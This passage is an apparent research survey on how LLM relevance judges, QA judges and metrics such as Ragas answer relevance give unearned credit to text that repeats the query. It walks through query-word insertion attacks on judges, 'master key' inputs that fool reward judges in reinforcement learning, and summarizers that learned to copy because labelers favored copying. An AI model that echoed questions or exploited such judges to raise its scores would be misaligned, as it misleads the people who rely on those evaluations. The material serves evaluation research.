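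Research on conversational style does not consistently show that people like having their style matched. Three experiments by Niederhoffer and Pennebaker (2002), included in McMahon's review, found no significant correlation between style matching and how highly people rated a conversation. In a study of couples by Bowen and colleagues (2017), matching was associated with more positive emotion when they discussed one partner's outside problem, but less when they discussed a strain in the relationship. So matching may strengthen whatever tone a conversation already has. Viewers rated presidential candidates more positively when the candidates matched their opponents' style, so labelers might also respond to matching in conversations they took no part in.

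### Chatbots that match their users

Two recent experiments tested whether people prefer a chatbot that talks the way they do, and neither found a clear preference for one. In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) had 162 US adults chat for ten minutes with a companion chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano. For half of them, the chatbot kept a friendly, moderately formal style. For the other half, software analyzed the user's last five messages before each reply and gave the model instructions on tone.

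Participants were less satisfied with the adaptive chatbot than with the fixed-style one (p = 0.009) and found it less personal (p = 0.046). They even rated it less adaptive, at 3.74 out of 5 compared with 4.14. Differences in trust and rapport were not significant. Brandt and Wang tested seven outcomes, and with a strict correction for that many tests, the satisfaction result would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold. They suggest that changes of style from one reply to the next made the chatbot seem incoherent.

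These results have little direct bearing on echoing. The software measured function words, such as pronouns, articles and prepositions, which a count of shared content words leaves out. It told the model to be casual or social, for example, but did not tell it to repeat anything. Matching declined over the conversation with the fixed-style chatbot and held steadier with the adaptive one, but average matching did not differ significantly between them. The replies also differed in content, because each person had a separate, open-ended conversation.

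In McMahon's study, each participant had six short debates with GPT-4o-mini, which took the opposite side on topics such as whether 21 should be the legal driving age worldwide. The model matched the participant's style and vocabulary in three debates and avoided them in the other three. Participants rated their agreement with each statement from 0 to 100 before and after the debate, and rated their trust in the two versions of the model at the end.

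Participants reported more trust in the version that matched their language, but the version that avoided it changed their opinions more. Neither difference was significant. The participants were mostly students and peers, and McMahon had not calculated how many people the experiment would need, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

The two versions also differed in their arguments, because McMahon let the model play a role to make the mismatched replies sound natural. The role was either an unemotional analyst who relied on evidence or a formal policy adviser who focused on consequences for society. Matching the user's style without copying their statements was also difficult. When McMahon told the model to mirror the user's style, it either did so too subtly or repeated the user's statements exactly.

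*Towards Stable and Personalised Profiles for Lexical Alignment in Spoken Human-Agent Dialogue* (Schaaij et al., 2025) describes an experiment by Srivastava and colleagues whose design could keep the information nearly the same while changing the wording. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a travel agent, wrote a reply, and a person corrected it. The model then reworded the corrected reply, either to use as many of the user's words and idioms as possible or to avoid them. The two versions differed significantly in how closely they matched the user's wording, which confirms that the rewording worked but does not measure which version users would rate higher. An experimenter could measure that by having people rate both versions of each reply, after checking that neither had gained or lost any facts.

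## Language models that label relevance

Many researchers now use LLMs to produce the relevance labels that paid assessors used to supply. Several teams have tested these LLM judges by putting a query's words into passages that don't answer it. Some judges gave such passages the top grade, while others almost never did.

### How a judge produces a label

To label a passage, a program fills in a template with the grading scale, the query and the passage, and sends it to a language model. The model calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The simplest prompt asks only for a number, so nearly all the probability should fall on the digits 0 to 3. The program usually takes the most likely digit as the label, then sends the next passage in a separate request.

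The scale reserves 2 and 3 for passages that contain an answer, but there is no separate step to check for one. A judge can therefore follow the scale most of the time and still give unearned credit to a passage that repeats the user's words without answering the question.

The main attraction of using language models to label relevance is that they cost less than human assessors. According to Mohtadi and Demartini's *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026), a standard TREC track needs six expert assessors working full time for several weeks. Alaofi and colleagues spent $2.63 to label 4,222 passages with Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, and $29.49 with GPT-4, or about 0.7 cents a passage.

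But judges often have less information than assessors do. TREC's organizers have traditionally supplemented each query with a description of what the searcher wants and a narrative that sets out what counts as relevant. In *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) compared judges given only the query with judges also given a description and narrative written by a language model. The query-only judges labelled many more documents relevant and agreed less with people. A judge given only the query "do goldfish grow" has little to go on besides those words and a guess at the searcher's intent.

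TREC now uses both people and models. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a track that kept human assessors for relevance and invited participants to submit automatic labels for comparison. The track's labelling prompt tells the judge not to count mere mentions of a topic. The organizers of another track had planned for NIST assessors to label answers from many language models, but NIST instead supplied reference answers to 37 questions and had GPT-5 compare the models' answers with them (*Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track*, 2026). A reference answer should make echoing less useful, because the judge can compare a model's answer with something other than the question.

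### Query words in the labels of nine models

Alaofi and colleagues tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three companies: Claude 3 Haiku and Opus from Anthropic, Command-R and Command-R+ from Cohere, and Llama 3 8B and 70B from Meta. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The 4,222 passages were search results for 129 queries in TREC's 2021 and 2022 deep learning tracks, and NIST assessors had already graded them.

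Each model received three prompts. The basic prompt asked only for a number, and the rationale prompt asked for an explanation before the number. The utility prompt told the model to imagine writing a report on the subject. It asked the model to score how well the passage matched the searcher's likely intent and how trustworthy the page was, and then to give an overall grade.

The assessors counted 33% of the passages as relevant, and most judges counted far more. The table gives results with the basic prompt for the five larger models. The last two columns show the average share of the query's words that appeared in false positives and in true negatives, which are passages that both the judge and the assessors rejected.

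| Judge | Passages labelled relevant | "Relevant" labels that assessors shared | "Not relevant" labels that assessors shared | Query words in false positives | Query words in true negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 61% | 49% | 92% | 78% | 68% |
| Command-R+ | 84% | 39% | 98% | 75% | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 49% | 94% | 78% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 53% | 56% | 92% | 80% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 69% | 84% | 81% | 71% |

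For every judge in the table, "not relevant" was a more reliable label than "relevant". The assessors had rejected 44% of the passages that GPT-4 labeled "relevant".

For all nine models, irrelevant passages labeled relevant contained a larger share of the query's words than irrelevant passages correctly rejected, by 5 to 11 percentage points. The relevant passages that the models missed also contained fewer of the query's words than the ones they accepted.

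A ten-point gap is only half a word in a five-word query, and it has two possible causes. The judges may have given credit for the words themselves, or the passages with more of the query's words may have come closer to an answer, making them harder to reject regardless of wording. GPT-4o's results suggest that closeness to an answer matters. Its gap was 10 points, as large as most, yet it was largely unaffected when Alaofi and colleagues added query words to passages.

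### Queries in text that cannot answer them

Alaofi and colleagues added the query's words to two kinds of text. The first was nonsense. For each of the 53 queries from 2021, they drew 100 words at random from the Brown corpus, a collection of American English. The second was real passages that both the assessors and the judge had labeled irrelevant. They sampled 50 of these for each of the 27 combinations of model and prompt. They inserted either the whole query at a random point or each of its words separately at random points.

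With the basic prompt, GPT-4 gave a 3 to about 26% of the nonsense texts that contained the whole query (about 14 of 53). The sample is small, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 40%. GPT-4 made this mistake less often when the texts contained the query's words separately, and less often with the other two prompts. Random words contain nothing a judge could mistake for an answer, so the scores of 3 must have been due to the query.

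GPT-4 made more errors on the real passages, but they were milder, mostly 1s with few 2s or 3s. Alaofi and colleagues counted every label above 0 as an error, which may be too strict here. Search systems had returned these passages for the same query, and a 1 means that a passage seems related to the query but doesn't answer it. A passage about cleaning fish tanks with "do goldfish grow" in the middle arguably deserves a 1.

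Most of the nine models were susceptible to some degree, and real passages generally caused larger average errors than nonsense. GPT-4o was highly resistant, particularly when the query was placed in nonsense. Lengthening the nonsense to 200 or 400 words had no consistent effect on most models, even though a single copy of the query then made up much less of the text. GPT-4, however, made more errors as the text grew.

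### Why good agreement did not reveal the failure

Researchers usually validate a judge by measuring how well it agrees with assessors on ordinary passages. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With the basic prompt, GPT-4o and the assessors agreed on whether a passage was relevant 79% of the time. Given how often each labelled a passage relevant, chance would produce 56% agreement, so kappa is about 0.52. For most of the larger models, agreement with the assessors fell within the range that earlier studies had measured between people on other collections.

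GPT-4's published accuracy and labelling rates imply agreement (kappa) of about 0.47 with the basic prompt, 0.49 with the rationale prompt and 0.43 with the utility prompt. A researcher who looked only at agreement would prefer the basic prompt to the utility prompt, even though GPT-4 was more likely to accept nonsense with the basic prompt.

Across all 27 combinations, the correlation between kappa and the average error in the query-word tests was −0.678, so judges that agreed more with people tended to make smaller errors. But differences in agreement accounted for less than half of the variation in error (r² = 0.46).

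Agreement scores can fail to reveal the problem because ordinary passages rarely contain the whole query in the middle of unrelated text. If such passages made up 2% of a collection, a judge that mislabeled all of them would lose only two points of accuracy. Kappa also doesn't show what the errors have in common, so a judge with scattered errors can have the same kappa as one whose errors nearly all favor passages that echo the query.

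### Separating the words from the answer

Yu and colleagues tested how judges respond to an answer that avoids the query's words, and to text that contains those words but no answer. The judges were four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, given prompts based on UMBRELA. The queries and passages came from TREC's 2019 and 2020 deep learning tracks.

All four models graded passages too high even before Yu and colleagues changed any of them. In the table, each cell gives the 2019 result first. The middle columns compare the models' grades on the 0 to 3 scale with the assessors' grades, and kappa comes from a separate test with yes-or-no labels.

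| Judge | Graded too high | Graded too low | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 50% / 51% | 12% / 8% | 0.30 / 0.27 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 62% / 67% | 8% / 5% | 0.25 / 0.16 |
| Mistral (7B) | 54% / 55% | 10% / 7% | 0.37 / 0.29 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 47% / 45% | 10% / 7% | 0.42 / 0.34 |

The models often gave irrelevant passages a 1 or a 2, but rarely a 3. The probability a model assigned to its chosen grade did little to help identify mistakes. For the 2019 passages, Gemma's probability averaged 0.989 on false positives and 0.987 on correctly accepted passages, so discarding its least confident labels would not remove the errors.

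When Yu and colleagues asked models which of two passages was better, the models often changed their choice after the passages swapped places. This happened in nearly a third of the pairs that combined one of the best passages for a query with an irrelevant one. When a model chose the same passage in both orders, it was right 85% to 93% of the time.

For the insertion test, Yu and colleagues took passages that both the assessors and the model had rejected, and added one sentence to the start of each. One version of the sentence answered the query without using its content words, like the sentence about orange cyprinids. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote these answers, and the researchers checked them by hand. A second version listed the query's content words as an example of word grouping, and a third was the query itself.

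The bare query had the largest effect. Gemma gave a 3 to most of the passages that began with it, while Mistral and Qwen were affected less. With the list of words, Gemma's grades were about as high as with a real answer, while Qwen's mostly stayed at 0. The list and the query contain the same content words, so the number of shared words can't explain why the query had a larger effect. The word order or the form of a question may have contributed. The list also describes its words as an example, which is a reason to discount them.

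Passages with a real answer mostly got a 1 or a 2 and rarely a 3. Yu and colleagues interpret this as under-rating of answers that lack the query's words. That is fair for the 1s, but a 2 was arguably correct because the answer was buried in other material. The unusual wording may also be partly responsible, since a person in a hurry might not recognize "orange cyprinids" as goldfish either. Adding "Goldfish grow throughout their lives" to the same passages would show how much using the query's words raises an answer's score.

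In this case, agreement partly predicted how easily a model could be misled. Qwen had the highest kappa in both years and was among the most resistant models, while Gemma had the lowest and was the easiest to mislead.

### Why GPT-4o seemed almost immune

Tamber and Lin found almost no effect on GPT-4o, which seems to conflict with the other two studies. The designs differed in several ways.

| | Alaofi and colleagues | Tamber and Lin | Yu and colleagues |
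|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | Nine models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o | GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B | Four open models, 3 to 8 billion parameters |
| Text that received the words | Random words, or rejected search results | Random words, or random web passages | Passages that TREC assessors had rejected |
| Position | Random | Start, middle or end | Start |
| Labels reported as errors | Any above 0 | 2 and 3 | Full range of labels |

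The choice of model explains the most. Alaofi and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the same kind of nonsense and, like Tamber and Lin, found GPT-4o highly resistant. Model size explains less. Llama 3.1 8B gave a score of 2 or higher to at most 5.4% of altered passages in all but one of Tamber and Lin's conditions, whereas the much more expensive GPT-4 gave a 3 to about a quarter of the nonsense texts it labeled.

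GPT-4's results varied with the prompt, but the prompt is unlikely to explain the difference between these two studies, because Tamber and Lin took theirs from Alaofi and colleagues.

The text around the inserted words probably matters too. Nearly all of Tamber and Lin's random web passages were on unrelated subjects. The rejected passages in the other two studies came from searches for the same query, and related material gives a judge more reason to expect an answer. Tamber and Lin also reported only labels of 2 and 3, which would have left out most of GPT-4's errors on real passages, because those were 1s.

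Wherever one copy of the query or its keywords was inserted, GPT-4o gave at most 0.6% of passages a score of 2 or higher, so position does not explain its resistance. Yu and colleagues put their sentences at the start and cited Tamber and Lin for the claim that insertions have the most influence there. But for query words, Tamber and Lin found that pattern mainly in retrievers and rerankers. Their Llama judge was misled by scrambled passages with the keywords at the end. When the keywords were at the start, it gave only 1.2% of the scrambled passages a 2 or higher, so a test that uses only the start can miss a judge's weakness.

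### Judges tested in 2026

No published study seems to have run an insertion test on a frontier model released in 2026. In the closest study, *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) inserted the query into passages from TREC's 2022 track and had two open models grade them. The false-positive rate rose from 22% to 27% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and from 26% to 38% for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The paper also gives lower starting rates, 19% and 23%. With those, the increases would be 8 and 15 points instead of 5 and 12. Qwen3-32B has four times as many parameters as the Qwen model that resisted relatively well in Yu and colleagues' tests. The experiments are not directly comparable, but they give no reason to assume that a larger model from the same family is safe.

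Other evidence suggests that shared words cause only some false positives. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B judge Wikipedia articles, including irrelevant ones from the top 100 of a ranking that combined many search systems. The model labelled about 70% of those irrelevant articles as relevant. If it was mainly matching words, it should have given higher probabilities of relevance to articles with higher BM25 scores, but the correlation was only 0.26 on one collection and 0.28 on the other. Saha and colleagues conclude that query terms were not strongly associated with the errors, contrary to Alaofi and colleagues' findings.

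That test could easily miss an effect. Articles ranked in the top 100 probably already contain many of the query's words, so word overlap varies less among them. If the model gave them all similar unearned credit, the correlation would still be weak.

Some judges are too strict. In the same study, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini correctly rejected 78% to 83% of the highly ranked irrelevant articles, but they missed 28% to 43% of the relevant ones. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight judges on whether cited sources were relevant. They rarely passed an irrelevant source, but they passed only 42.9% to 72.0% of all sources, compared with 79.3% for the reference labels. Strictness limits unearned credit of any kind, but neither study added query words to a text, so neither measured how much echoing would raise its grade.

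Other recent judges are still too generous. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) found that judges based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet graded passages from the 2021 track too high, even when they had human labels to work from. *NormasTCU* (Fernandes, Castro et al., 2026) found that three models graded Brazilian legal documents too high. These results don't isolate echoing either. The effect of echoing persists in at least two fairly recent open models, but its size in the strongest current judges is unknown.

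### Effects on test collections

A test collection consists of documents, queries and relevance labels. Researchers use it to compare search systems by how many relevant documents each one returns and how high it ranks them. Alaofi and colleagues point out that many of the passages that need labels are irrelevant ones that a search system returned because they contained the query's words. A language model that rewards echoing is therefore likely to be given many passages that it could mislabel as relevant.

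Suppose a word-matching system's top ten results include four answers and four passages that repeat the user's wording without answering the question, while another system's top ten include five answers and no such passages. With accurate labels, 40% of the first system's results are relevant and 50% of the second's. If the model judging relevance accepts half of the echoing passages, the first system's score rises to 60%, above the better system's 50%.

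A judge that overrates every system's results by a similar amount can still put the systems in the right order. Fernandes and colleagues ranked 15 search systems with human labels and again with the judges' labels, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau often exceeded 0.90 for two measures that give more credit to relevant results near the top. At 0.90, the rankings disagree on about 5 of the 105 pairs. The judges' labels were less reliable for measures that count relevant documents in the top ten regardless of their order.

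The best systems are harder to tell apart. Saha and colleagues cite experiments in which tau fell to about 0.51 among the top 20 systems, so roughly one pair in four switched order. Researchers need those comparisons to be right to know whether a new method beats the current best one.

Too many relevant labels can also hide differences between systems. With the basic prompt, Command-R+ marked 84% of the passages in Alaofi and colleagues' study as relevant, and all the passages came from systems' top ten results. Under those labels, most systems would score well, with little room for a better system to score higher.

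The errors also may not average out over many queries. Mohtadi and Demartini found that language-model judges and people disagreed most often about particular kinds of query, including requests for definitions, questions about policy and ambiguous queries. Adding more queries of these kinds would reproduce the disagreement.

### Effects on rankers trained with the labels

Developers can also use a judge's labels to train a ranker. If the judge gives a high label of 2 to a passage that echoes the query without answering it, or a low label of 1 to an answer in different words, that label trains the ranker to rely more on matching words. Alaofi and colleagues warn of this risk but did not train a ranker to measure it.

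As with human labels, evaluating that ranker with the same judge would hide the problem. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* illustrates the circularity with a deliberately absurd case in which researchers define the relevant documents as BM25's top 20 results, so BM25 gets a perfect score. Using a judge inside a search system can still bring real improvements, and the article notes that these have held up when people assessed the results. It objects to relying on a judge's past agreement with people after developers have built that judge's signal into the systems it grades.

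The article recommends checking the judge against fresh human labels in every round of evaluation. Those checks would catch unearned credit for echoing only if they included passages that repeat the query without answering it and passages that answer it in different words.

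## Question answering: distractors and answers that repeat the question

The wording of a question can lead to two kinds of failure in a system that answers questions from documents. The system may take a wrong answer from a sentence that merely resembles the question, or it may give an empty answer that repeats the question, and a scorer may give it credit. Fixing one failure may not fix the other.

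### Distractor sentences in 2017

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) demonstrated the first failure on SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. The system has to find the stretch of text in the paragraph that answers each question. Jia and Liang ended the paragraph with an added sentence that looked like the question but did not change the answer.

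In one paragraph, John Elway leads the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. When asked "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?", a system called BiDAF correctly answered "John Elway". After Jia and Liang added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." to the paragraph, BiDAF answered "Jeff Dean".

They produced most of these distractors in four steps:

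1. A program replaces some of the question's words with antonyms or with similar names and numbers. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, in this case "Central Park".
3. It combines the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
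4. Crowdworkers correct the grammar, and three others remove any sentence that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the real answer.

Jia and Liang measured accuracy with the F1 score, which gives partial credit when a system's answer shares some words with the correct one. For each question, they used whichever approved distractor lowered the system's score most. The average score of sixteen published systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4. A randomly chosen distractor lowered the average to 46.6, while people who saw the random distractors lost only 3.4 points.

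Shared words are only part of the explanation. The Jeff Dean sentence contains two of the question's six content words ("quarterback" and "Bowl"), while the sentence about Elway contains four. A system that only counted matching words would have chosen the right sentence. The Jeff Dean sentence resembles the question in looser ways, since it has 37 where the question has 38 and puts "quarterback" directly before a name.

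Two other results are clearer evidence that the shared wording itself caused the errors. The systems did better on short questions, where changing one word removes much of the overlap between the question and the distractor. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the cases where the BiDAF ensemble, which combines several copies of the system, kept its correct answer, but only 11.8% of the cases where it switched to a wrong one. The ensemble also did better when the original paragraph repeated a phrase from the question, because the real answer then had some overlap too.

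Jia and Liang also tried adding gibberish to the paragraphs. A search program assembled ten words, keeping the ones that lowered a particular system's score the most. In one version it could choose only from common English words, and in the other it could also use the question's words. The table gives average scores for the four systems they studied most closely.

| Text added to the paragraph | Average F1 |
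|---|---|
| None | 76 |
| Random approved distractor | 43 |
| Most damaging approved distractor | 31 |
| Ten common words | 46 |
| Ten words, with the question's words available | 7 |

The gibberish had no meaning that a system could mistake for an answer, so the drop from 46 to 7 suggests that the question's words had a very large effect. But much of the drop depended on tailoring the words to one system. When Jia and Liang gave the same strings to the other three systems, the scores were mostly between 45 and 61.

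Training on distractors helped less than it first appeared to. After Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF with a distractor in each training paragraph, its score on paragraphs with distractors rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they used different fake answers and moved the distractor to the beginning of the paragraph, the retrained system scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

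*Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) describes how other researchers later made the distractors more varied to prevent this kind of shortcut. SQuAD 2.0 added questions that the paragraph doesn't answer, so a system could no longer assume that the closest match was correct. The 2017 systems were built for this one task and could only copy text from the paragraph, so their scores are a poor guide to what a current language model would do.

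### Choosing between pages that disagree

Language models that answer from search results often have to choose between pages that contradict each other. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) studied this choice in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, using controversial yes-or-no questions such as "is aspartame linked to cancer". They gave a model one web paragraph that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", told it to use only those texts, and recorded its answer.

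They measured how convincing a paragraph was by its win rate, the share of these contests in which the model's answer matched the paragraph's. For example, a "yes" paragraph paired with six opposing paragraphs, once in each order, is in twelve contests. If the model answers "yes" in nine of them, the win rate is 75%.

Wan and colleagues then edited the "yes" paragraphs and measured the change in their win rates. Some edits made a paragraph more relevant to the question, and others changed its style or added signs of credibility. The table lists the main edits and, for each, the average length of the longest run of words that the edited paragraph shared with the question.

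| Edit | Type | Longest shared run (words) |
|---|---|---|
| Put "The following text is about the question:" and the question in front | Relevance | 6.89 |
| Rewrite the text to emphasize sentences that answer the question | Relevance | 5.08 |
| Add one sentence that makes the answer obvious | Relevance | 3.64 |
| Add sentences with keywords related to the question | Relevance | 2.47 |
| Add information on the general topic | Style | 2.46 |
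| Add scientific references | Style | 2.38 |
| Make the text sound more confident | Style | 2.17 |
| Make the text sound more objective | Style | 2.15 |

The relevance edits substantially raised win rates, compared with adding "Thanks for reading!" to the end of the text. The style edits mostly made no difference or lowered them.

Some of the gain was earned, because a sentence that makes a paragraph's answer obvious gives the model useful information, and a rewrite that emphasizes the answer can too. Putting the question in front of the paragraph is the clearest case of echoing, because it adds no evidence for either side. It probably didn't help by making unclear paragraphs understandable, since Wan and colleagues had already removed paragraphs whose position the model misread.

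Length or position could explain some of the difference, because "Thanks for reading!" is shorter than the added question and comes at the other end of the text. Only "yes" paragraphs received the edits, so anything in the added question that nudged a model toward "yes" would also have looked like a gain for the paragraph. Adding the same question to the "no" paragraphs would test that.

Closeness of topic seems to have mattered more than shared phrases. In the unedited paragraphs, embedding similarity to the question was strongly correlated with win rate for every model except GPT-4. The longest shared run of words had a weaker correlation. GPT-4's result is based on only 38 paragraphs, compared with 242 to 334 for the other models. The keyword edit also fits this pattern, since the longest shared run was about as long after that edit as after adding general information. However, the keyword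 edit could have added scattered words from the question, which that measure would miss.

Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on relevance and ignore features that people find important. Their evidence is stronger for the first claim than for the second. A language model added the scientific references on request, and the contact details in another edit belonged to a fake author. It is reasonable for a model to ignore such details if it cannot check them, even if they would impress a person. The comparison with people also comes from earlier research, since Wan and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge the edited paragraphs.

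Wan and colleagues had the models rate the credibility of individual paragraphs from one to five. These ratings had little correlation with the win rates, so they would not have revealed the effect.

All five models in the study date from 2023, so the size of the effect may be quite different in current ones. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) looked at the related issue of credibility and found that a language model used unreliable evidence in its answers, and its confidence did not properly reflect that unreliability. Irrelevant evidence lowered its confidence on most measures, so the model did not treat all added text as support. But the experiments did not vary how many words the evidence shared with the question, so they do not directly test echoing.

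### Judges that see the question repeated as an answer

The second failure happens after a system has replied. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tested for it by giving LLM judges the question as the answer to grade. They used 400 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short answers. Each judge saw the question, one or more reference answers, and a response, and had to output "correct" or "incorrect".

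Thakur and colleagues tried four dummy responses: a reference answer copied exactly, the words "Yes" and "Sure", and the question repeated word for word. If the question asks which Australian Roger Federer beat to win his first Wimbledon title, the judge should accept "Mark Philippoussis" and reject the other three responses.

The nine judges ranged from Google's small Gemma 2B to GPT-4 Turbo. As a group, they were good at rejecting answers that just repeated the question, but worse at rejecting "Yes" and "Sure". Llama 2 70B stood out for accepting many dummy answers, although it agreed fairly well with people on real ones. Its Scott's pi, a measure of agreement that allows for chance much like kappa, was 0.69, compared with about 0.88 for the best judges. Some judges also rejected exact copies of a reference answer, so they were not simply checking for a match.

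Thakur and colleagues suggest that judges can reject a plausible wrong answer by comparing it with the reference, but may get confused when the response is unrelated to the question. That could explain the mistakes with "Yes" and "Sure". It doesn't explain why judges handled the repeated question better, because a question is no easier to compare with the reference answer, "Mark Philippoussis", than "Yes" is. "Yes" may look like a confirmation of the correct answer just above it in the prompt, while a repeated question is clearly not an answer.

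Unlike Wan and colleagues' results, this test concerns the exact words of the question. Its result is encouraging, but the test covers only the easiest case to catch, because the response was phrased as a question and the judge was given the right answer. A judge without a reference answer would have to detect that "Roger Federer's first Wimbledon title came against an Australian opponent" doesn't name the opponent.

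Judges had trouble detecting incomplete answers, even with a reference. In a hand-checked set of wrong answers, GPT-4 Turbo caught 98.3% of those that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those that gave part of the required answer. Llama 3 70B caught 96.6% and 23.3%. A response that restates the question and adds a vague detail may therefore be more likely to pass than a verbatim copy of the question, although Thakur and colleagues did not test that combination.

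TechTalks' *LLM-as-a-judge easily fooled by a single token, study finds* (2025) describes a later study, which found that superficial inputs it calls "master keys" could consistently fool judges that compare a response with a reference. The researchers studied these inputs in reinforcement learning, where the judge's verdict becomes the reward that trains another model. The finding is closer to the results for "Yes" and "Sure" than to those for the repeated question. It is evidence that a reference answer doesn't protect a judge from every empty response, but not that judges reward echoing.

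### How Ragas scores the relevance of an answer

Many developers have no reference answers to compare with. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, introduced a widely used toolkit for evaluating systems that answer from retrieved documents without references. One of its scores, answer relevance, is meant to measure how directly an answer addresses the question. It works backward from the answer:

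1. A language model reads the answer, without the original question, and writes a question that the answer would fit. It does this several times, three by default.
2. An embedding model converts the original question and each of the new questions into vectors.
3. The toolkit calculates the cosine between the original question's vector and each new question's vector.
4. The average of those cosines is the score.

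For an original question q and n generated questions q₁ to qₙ, the formula is

answer relevance = (1/n) × Σ cos(q, qᵢ)

Ragas' *Response Relevancy* score usually falls between 0 and 1, although the cosines it is based on can range from −1 to 1. In the toolkit's documentation, the example question is "When was the first super bowl?", and the answer "The first superbowl was held on Jan 15, 1967" scores about 0.917.

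According to the documentation, the method is based on the idea that if an answer correctly addresses a question, someone could probably reconstruct the question from the answer. That is plausible for answers in full sentences. But the score also depends on the converse, that if someone can reconstruct the question from an answer, the answer addresses it. A restated question is an obvious counterexample, because it makes the question very easy to reconstruct without answering it.

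The three answers below are to the question about boiling a large egg. Each has one generated question and a cosine, both invented for illustration.

| Answer | Question a model might write | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| "A large egg should boil for ten minutes." | "How long should a large egg boil?" | 0.97 |
| "It is important to consider how long a large egg should boil." | "How long should a large egg boil?" | 0.97 |
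| "Ten minutes." | "How long does it take?" | 0.50 |

The model writes the same question for the first two answers, so they get the same score, even though only one gives a time. The short answer is correct but doesn't mention eggs, so the model has to guess its topic. If the model instead wrote "What should you consider when boiling a large egg?" for the second answer, that question's cosine might fall to 0.85. With two questions like the earlier one and one like this, the average would still be 0.93.

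The documentation's example of an incomplete answer shows how an answer that repeats the question could score higher than one that gives useful information. The question asks where France is and what its capital is. "France is in western Europe" scores low because the questions a model writes from it leave out the capital. "It is useful to know where France is and what its capital is" gives neither fact, but it would probably score higher because it mentions both parts of the question.

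This effect comes from similar meaning rather than shared words. "The right cooking time for a big hen's egg matters a great deal" shares only "egg" with the original question, but a model given that sentence would probably still write a question about how long to cook an egg. Repeating the user's words is a reliable way to help the model recover the question.

Es and colleagues' validation would not have detected the problem, because none of the comparisons involved an answer that only restated the question. They had ChatGPT write a question for each of 50 Wikipedia pages, then a normal answer and a deliberately incomplete one. The metric matched human annotators' choice of the more relevant answer in 78% of pairs, compared with 52% when ChatGPT scored the answers from 0 to 10 and 40% when it picked the better one. These figures support using the metric to detect missing information.

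The score can also be hard to interpret. *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (2024) found that some of the generated questions were incorrect or trivial paraphrases. It objected mainly to treating cosine similarity as an absolute measure of relevance. A score of 0.9 is useful for comparing answers under the same embedding model, but it doesn't mean an answer is 90% relevant.

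### Evasive answers and the combined score

Neither the 2023 description of the metric nor the explanation of the method in Ragas's documentation includes a special rule for evasive answers. NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy* describes a reimplementation that mirrors Ragas's core logic and copies its prompts. In that version, the language model can flag an answer as noncommittal each time it writes a question, and the final score is 0 if it flags the answer every time.

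The rule should catch "I don't know", but it may not catch a confident restatement. "It is important to consider how long a large egg should boil" makes a definite claim, though not the one the user wanted. The rule is weaker still because it requires every flag to agree. If the model had an 80% chance of flagging that sentence on each of three independent attempts, all three would flag it only 51% of the time, and the sentence would keep its full score the other 49%. A system that answers "I don't know" would then get 0, while one that restates the question could score above 0.9.

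Developers still use the metric in 2026. *ragR* (2026), a toolkit for the R programming language, includes it among four measures and recommends considering them together. *Evaluating Chunking Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Academic Texts* (2026) combines it with faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved text supports, to penalize answers that sound relevant but have no support.

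Faithfulness helps detect invented facts, such as a wrong boiling time, but it is less useful against a restatement, which makes few claims that could be wrong. Suppose the system has retrieved a page that says timing matters when boiling eggs. The page supports the answer's only claim, that the time is important to consider, so faithfulness is 1 out of 1. The answer could get close to the maximum on both scores without telling the cook when to take the egg out.

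## Summarization: labelers who preferred copied sentences

In summarization, a model can echo the source document. Copying has an advantage here, since a sentence taken from an article rarely misstates it. That makes it harder to tell which part of a high score is unearned.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) is the clearest early case. Labelers in this OpenAI experiment preferred copied sentences when comparing summaries, and the models trained on their choices learned to copy.

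### Training on 60,000 choices

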